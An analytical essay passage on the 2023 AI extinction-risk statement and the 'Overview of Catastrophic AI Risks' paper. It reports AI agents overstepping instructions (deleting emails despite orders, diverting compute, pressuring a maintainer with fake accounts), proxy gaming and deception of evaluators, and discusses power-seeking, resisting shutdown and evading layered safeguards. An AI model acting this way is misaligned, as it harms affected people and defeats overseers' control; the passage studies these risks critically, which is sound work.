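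The companies had access to the government. Three chief executives discussed regulation with Sunak days before signing the statement. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* noted that one of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, was also a government adviser on AI.

The objection is therefore a reason to give less weight to the signatures of Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and to some extent to those of employees who owned shares. It also applies to some signatories whose titles did not reveal a financial interest, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's fortune also paid for most of the grants to CAIS described earlier.

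The charge of self-interest has much less force against Hinton, who had just left Google, or against Bengio, Russell and the many professors with no AI company to promote. Academics can gain attention and research money from a warning too, but that is a weaker motive than a stake in a company. The charge also can't explain why AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, since their answers brought them no publicity. And a motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false.

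Meta's absence is hard to explain if warnings of extinction were simply good advertising, since Meta would have had the same reason to join in. But it fits the theory of regulatory capture, because Meta was giving its models away and strict licensing would have hurt that strategy.

The companies' response to a 2024 California bill is more informative. SB 1047, which the legislature passed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Google opposed it, while Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The opposition from OpenAI and Google is evidence against the view that the companies signed the statement in order to bring on regulation. It also shows how little signing had committed them to. They could reply that they wanted federal rules or a better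 bill, which would be consistent with the statement.

### The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics

Critics also object that the statement groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists know how a virus spreads and how a nuclear weapon destroys a city, and both have killed people on a vast scale. Nobody has seen an AI system cause comparable harm, and experts disagree about how one would. The critics conclude that the statement makes AI seem as serious a threat as the other two without similar evidence.

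Hendrycks responded by comparing the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution even though "we haven't quite developed the bomb yet," STV News reported. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger must be demonstrated before people prepare for it. It is weaker on how the danger would arise, because the physicists had a fairly specific account of how a bomb would work. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and by 1939 physicists had discovered fission and could work out what a bomb would need. CAIS tried to supply such an account for AI in its long paper of June 2023.

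The critics' premise is also only partly true. Known mechanisms explain how nuclear war and pandemics kill millions of people, but they don't establish that either could cause extinction. No war or pandemic has come close to doing so, and scientists still disagree about whether a nuclear winter could kill everyone. Claims that any of the three dangers could cause extinction rely on extrapolation, and the claim about AI relies on it more because there have been no smaller AI disasters to extrapolate from.

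In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger describes three incidents from early 2026 that he thinks begin to fill this gap. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. A third, in China, reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger calls three cases in three weeks a pattern, but whether they form one depends on how many agents were running and how often they behaved as intended, which he doesn't estimate. The cases show that AI agents can act against instructions outside a laboratory, but not how an agent could kill everyone.

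### Later statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both this and the 2023 statement, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the 2023 one.

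That split was not visible in 2023, when the scientists and the executives agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority. The three companies' leaders did not sign the later statement, which asked developers to stop. They may still have been sincere, since someone can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and also that a ban would fail or let somebody worse take the lead.

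Anthropic has relied on a version of that argument. In September 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Krueger says the company argued that others were racing ahead. He thinks it could still promise to stop if the others do. That would address much of Anthropic's stated worry, because it would not have to fall behind while its rivals continued.

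On 18 November 2026 CAIS published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who had also signed the 2023 statement. CAIS's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

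On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

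"I wish the world had listened in 2023," Krueger wrote of the statement in March 2026. "It didn't." He is clearly right if listening means the global shutdown of advanced AI development that he now wants. The statement asked for much less, and by that lower standard at least one government listened a little, since Krueger was a research director on the founding team of Britain's AI institute in 2023.

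## The four sources of catastrophic risk in the June 2023 paper

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (the Overview), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) tried to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, a risk the statement names but does not explain. All three worked at CAIS. They wrote the paper for a wide audience and mixed its arguments with short fictional stories of disaster. The version now online was revised in October 2023 and includes some material from after June, such as a citation of a September video.

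"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is intentional harm. An AI race is a structural danger, because competition pushes people into risks that none of them wants. Organizational risks are accidents. Rogue AIs are a danger internal to the technology, because the system itself pursues goals against human interests. The paper describes what could go wrong without offering a forecast, and it notes that some of the catastrophes are more likely than others and that some could not happen together.

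### Malicious use

In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, released a poisonous liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult lacked the skill to do harm on the scale it wanted, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could give similar groups that skill. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number. If one person in a million would release a pathogen given the ability, a group of 30,000 would contain 0.03 such people on average. If AI assistants raised the number of people with the ability to 3 million, the average would rise to three.

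This argument assumes that the newcomers are as likely to attack as the experts, and that skill is what holds attackers back. The paper's main example supports only part of it. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. It generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours, including the nerve agent VX. These were designs on a computer, and a terrorist would still have had to make one and spread it.

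The main remedy is to restrict access to dangerous capabilities. Developers would offer them only through cloud services, check who their customers are, and show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before letting anyone download it. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also favours legal liability for developers, which CAIS had endorsed on 5 June, because it would give companies a reason to take care and buy insurance. Liability would work less well for a pandemic that killed millions, because no company could pay for the damage.

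"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" acknowledges that restricting access creates the opposite danger. A government that kept the strongest AI for itself could use it to watch and manipulate everybody else. Dictatorships have always needed many willing officials and are vulnerable when the dictator dies, but AI could do the officials' work and would not die. The paper favors having a democratically accountable body control the most dangerous systems, with no more surveillance than necessary, but says little about how countries would achieve this.

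Restrictions may also not last long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about half a year in cybersecurity. A hacking ability that one company keeps behind safeguards may therefore soon be available without them.

### The AI race

Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make AI companies release unsafe systems, as it did with Ford and the Pinto. In the 1960s Ford faced growing competition from foreign carmakers and planned to produce the new car in only 25 months. People died because Ford put the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision.

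Competition between armies could also lead them to hand decisions to AI. An army that lets AI retaliate automatically can respond faster, so its rivals have a reason to do the same, and a false alarm could then start a war before anyone could stop it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a malfunction and did not pass the warning on. An automated system might have launched a counterstrike.

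*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also explains why a leader might knowingly risk extinction. It gives the example of a leader who thinks that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. The paper says a rational leader may accept a 10% chance of extinction to avoid near-certain defeat.

Whether this is rational depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. If the harm of defeat is 1 and the harm of extinction is *k*, going ahead has an expected harm of 0.1 × *k* and holding back has an expected harm of 0.99. Going ahead is therefore better only if extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

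That figure is low. A leader who cared equally about all 8 billion people would have to consider defeat as bad as roughly 800 million deaths. For a leader who cared only about a nation of 100 million, the equivalent would be about 10 million deaths, which is more plausible in a war for survival. The calculation also assumes that going ahead guarantees victory. If going ahead still left a 50% chance of defeat, the threshold would fall to 4.9.

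The other side's leader can reason the same way. If both go ahead and each programme carries an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is 19%, and neither side gains an advantage. Both would be safer if both held back, but each would need to trust the other or check on it. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" therefore recommends international agreements with verification, safety regulations that apply to every company, and perhaps a joint public project like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

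Such agreements take a long time to reach. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reported that the governments had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

### Natural selection among AI systems

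The Overview's chapter on races draws on an earlier and more ambitious argument. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the idea of competition to the AI systems themselves. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for evolution by natural selection:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
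- Some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, and AI meets all three. Developers build many different systems, they base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AIs. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Over many generations, the most successful systems would be those that deceive people, seek power and avoid deactivation. People could not rely on AIs to cooperate with them either. Humans evolved to cooperate partly because they could return each other's favours, but they would have little to offer systems that think hundreds of times faster.

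He uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of humans, whatever its intentions. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. A power loom would also meet this definition. Showing that selection favours AIs that are selfish in this weak sense is much easier than showing that it favours AIs that would resist being switched off.

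In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich find a similar shift in meaning in his use of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions apply to both wild populations and dog breeding. Wild animals evolved to look after themselves, but many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive ones reproduce. They think AI is closer to dog breeding, since people decide which systems to build, copy and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They do not claim that breeding makes AI safe, since an army could breed AI to kill just as people have bred dogs to fight.

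They also question whether market competition makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, thanks to regulation, better engineering and passengers who care about safety. But the comparison is imperfect, because passengers die when an airliner crashes, which gives them a strong reason to choose a safe airline. A company whose AI quietly deceives regulators may benefit from the deception while other people are harmed. Having humans choose which AIs to use doesn't protect people if buyers choose products that harm others.

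Hendrycks and colleagues make roughly this reply in the Overview. They say humans have only "nominal influence" over the selection of AIs, because a developer that picks a safer but less competitive system will lose to one that doesn't. An intelligent system might also work out what its developers want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This answer defends their criticism of the evolutionary argument but does little to reduce concern about deception itself, which they agree could cause a catastrophe by other means.

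The debate has continued in biology. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems evolve in an open environment without that control. They warn that AI able to evolve may soon emerge. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomed their attention to evolution but thought that such AI was further off than they suggested. He recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that he then published a commentary in PNAS, where their paper had appeared, and that the three wrote a short reply published with it.

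The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Müller and his colleagues want to prevent this and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, recommend that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

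*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and adds that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and even sycophantic. This is a good reason to doubt that today's selection favours a drive to dominate. But sycophancy also fits Hendrycks's prediction that AIs could spread by merely appearing useful, because a chatbot that flatters its users serves their immediate wishes at the expense of their interests.

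### Organizational risks

Careful people with no competitors can still cause a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in complex systems, because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that an important valve was closed. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is more exposed to such accidents than nuclear power, because engineers understand reactors far better than the inner workings of AI.

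*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives an example of an accident at OpenAI. While cleaning up code, researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The training then rewarded what they had meant to discourage, and overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. A similar mistake with a far more capable system could do much more damage.

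Organisations can't prevent every accident, so *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends several layers of defence to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes. These include outside testers who try to break the system, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and strong information security. If a company has three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and they fail independently, only 0.1% of those requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

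Real safeguards often share weaknesses. If one dangerous request in 20 is worded in a way that gets past all three, at least 5% get through, fifty times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. The company might not notice the problem, because each safeguard would still miss only 10% when tested alone. An attacker, or an AI trying to escape control, would also look for the shared weakness instead of making requests at random. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends diverse safeguards, which are less likely to share weaknesses.

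The Overview also recommends that companies appoint a chief risk officer, have an internal audit team report directly to the board, and put at least 30% of their research scientists on safety. Its story about a weak safety culture shows how such measures can fail. A chief risk officer warns against training a stronger model, the other executives outvote her because nothing has gone badly wrong so far, and she resigns without telling the public.

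A small accident in July 2026 shows why monitoring matters. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

### Rogue AIs

Hendrycks and colleagues treat rogue AIs as a danger unique to this technology because an AI with goals of its own, unlike an oil spill, might resist the people trying to contain it. They discuss four ways in which people could lose control of AI. Bengio's essay on rogue AIs described some of the same dangers.

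The best documented is proxy gaming, in which an AI scores well on a measurable stand-in for what people want without doing what they want. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and set its own on fire, yet it scored more than it would have by finishing the race. A more capable system would be better at finding such loopholes, and exploiting them in the real world could hurt people.

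An AI's goals might also change over time, which the Overview calls goal drift. People first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. In the same way, an AI that often succeeds when it has more computing power might come to want computing power even when it has no use for it. This would require systems that keep adapting after their initial training. The Overview calls this part the "most speculative", and almost all its evidence here comes from people and societies.

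Their argument about power-seeking has three premises:

- People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
- Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still be attractive enough to deploy.
- Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" calls these premises plausible but not certain. The first looks strong in 2026, when companies already sell AI agents widely. The last is the most doubtful, because an AI may do many tasks well without seeking control over people. The paper supports this premise with the idea of instrumental convergence. Even an AI that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't fetch anything otherwise.

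The conclusion is sensitive to how confident one is in each premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all three at 51%. At 30% each, the chance would be under 3%. Even if all three were true, the agents would seek power but might not gain it.

Deception could hide all these problems. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The paper warns that a much more capable AI could behave well in safety tests and then turn on people once it was hard to switch off. It recommends that companies not give AI open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, until research shows that this is safe. It also calls for research on making AI honest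 and understanding its inner workings, and for an off-switch that countries would share.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that during a July test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less if told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. This supports the Overview's point that an AI can know what is moral without acting on it.

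The incident is weaker evidence for power-seeking. The model was taking a cybersecurity test with internet access and had its cyber safeguards turned off, and the institute said no harm resulted.

### How the dangers combine

The four sources can make one another worse. A company in a race might save money on security, and thieves might then steal its model and sell it to terrorists, who use it in an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, but they don't compare the four sources numerically. Races do make the other dangers worse, which is a good reason to take them seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger happened when competition was weak, which shows that ending the race would not be enough.

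A disaster can be hard to assign to one category because the causes overlap. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists the Overview's four categories among many rival schemes and calls the choice of categories in this literature "fairly subjective". He prefers to describe each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI or several cause it. He also wants researchers to trace each step from a capability to a disaster.

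Chin's method would make it easier to see which step a safeguard is supposed to block, but it still requires judgement. For example, he classes biological attacks among risks whose effects fall mainly on those directly involved, a description that fits a pandemic poorly. The Overview's four causes are still useful to a general reader because each suggests a different kind of remedy.

The bigger weakness is that the authors give no probabilities for their scenarios. They rely heavily on analogies and stories, which can show that a disaster is conceivable but not that it is likely. Some of the anecdotes are also less reliable than they seem. To illustrate poor safety culture, the authors repeat a former launch officer's claim that the US Air Force once set the codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. The article they cite is headlined "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never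 '00000000'", but they don't mention the denial.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for developers to go slowly until the existential risk from AI is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. That limit amounts to 80,000 expected deaths among people alive today. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could prevent even 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive today, such a strict limit could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. The paper's case for the limit depends on the value of all the future generations that would never exist if humanity went extinct, and it argues that people excited about humanity's long future in space should be the most willing to wait.
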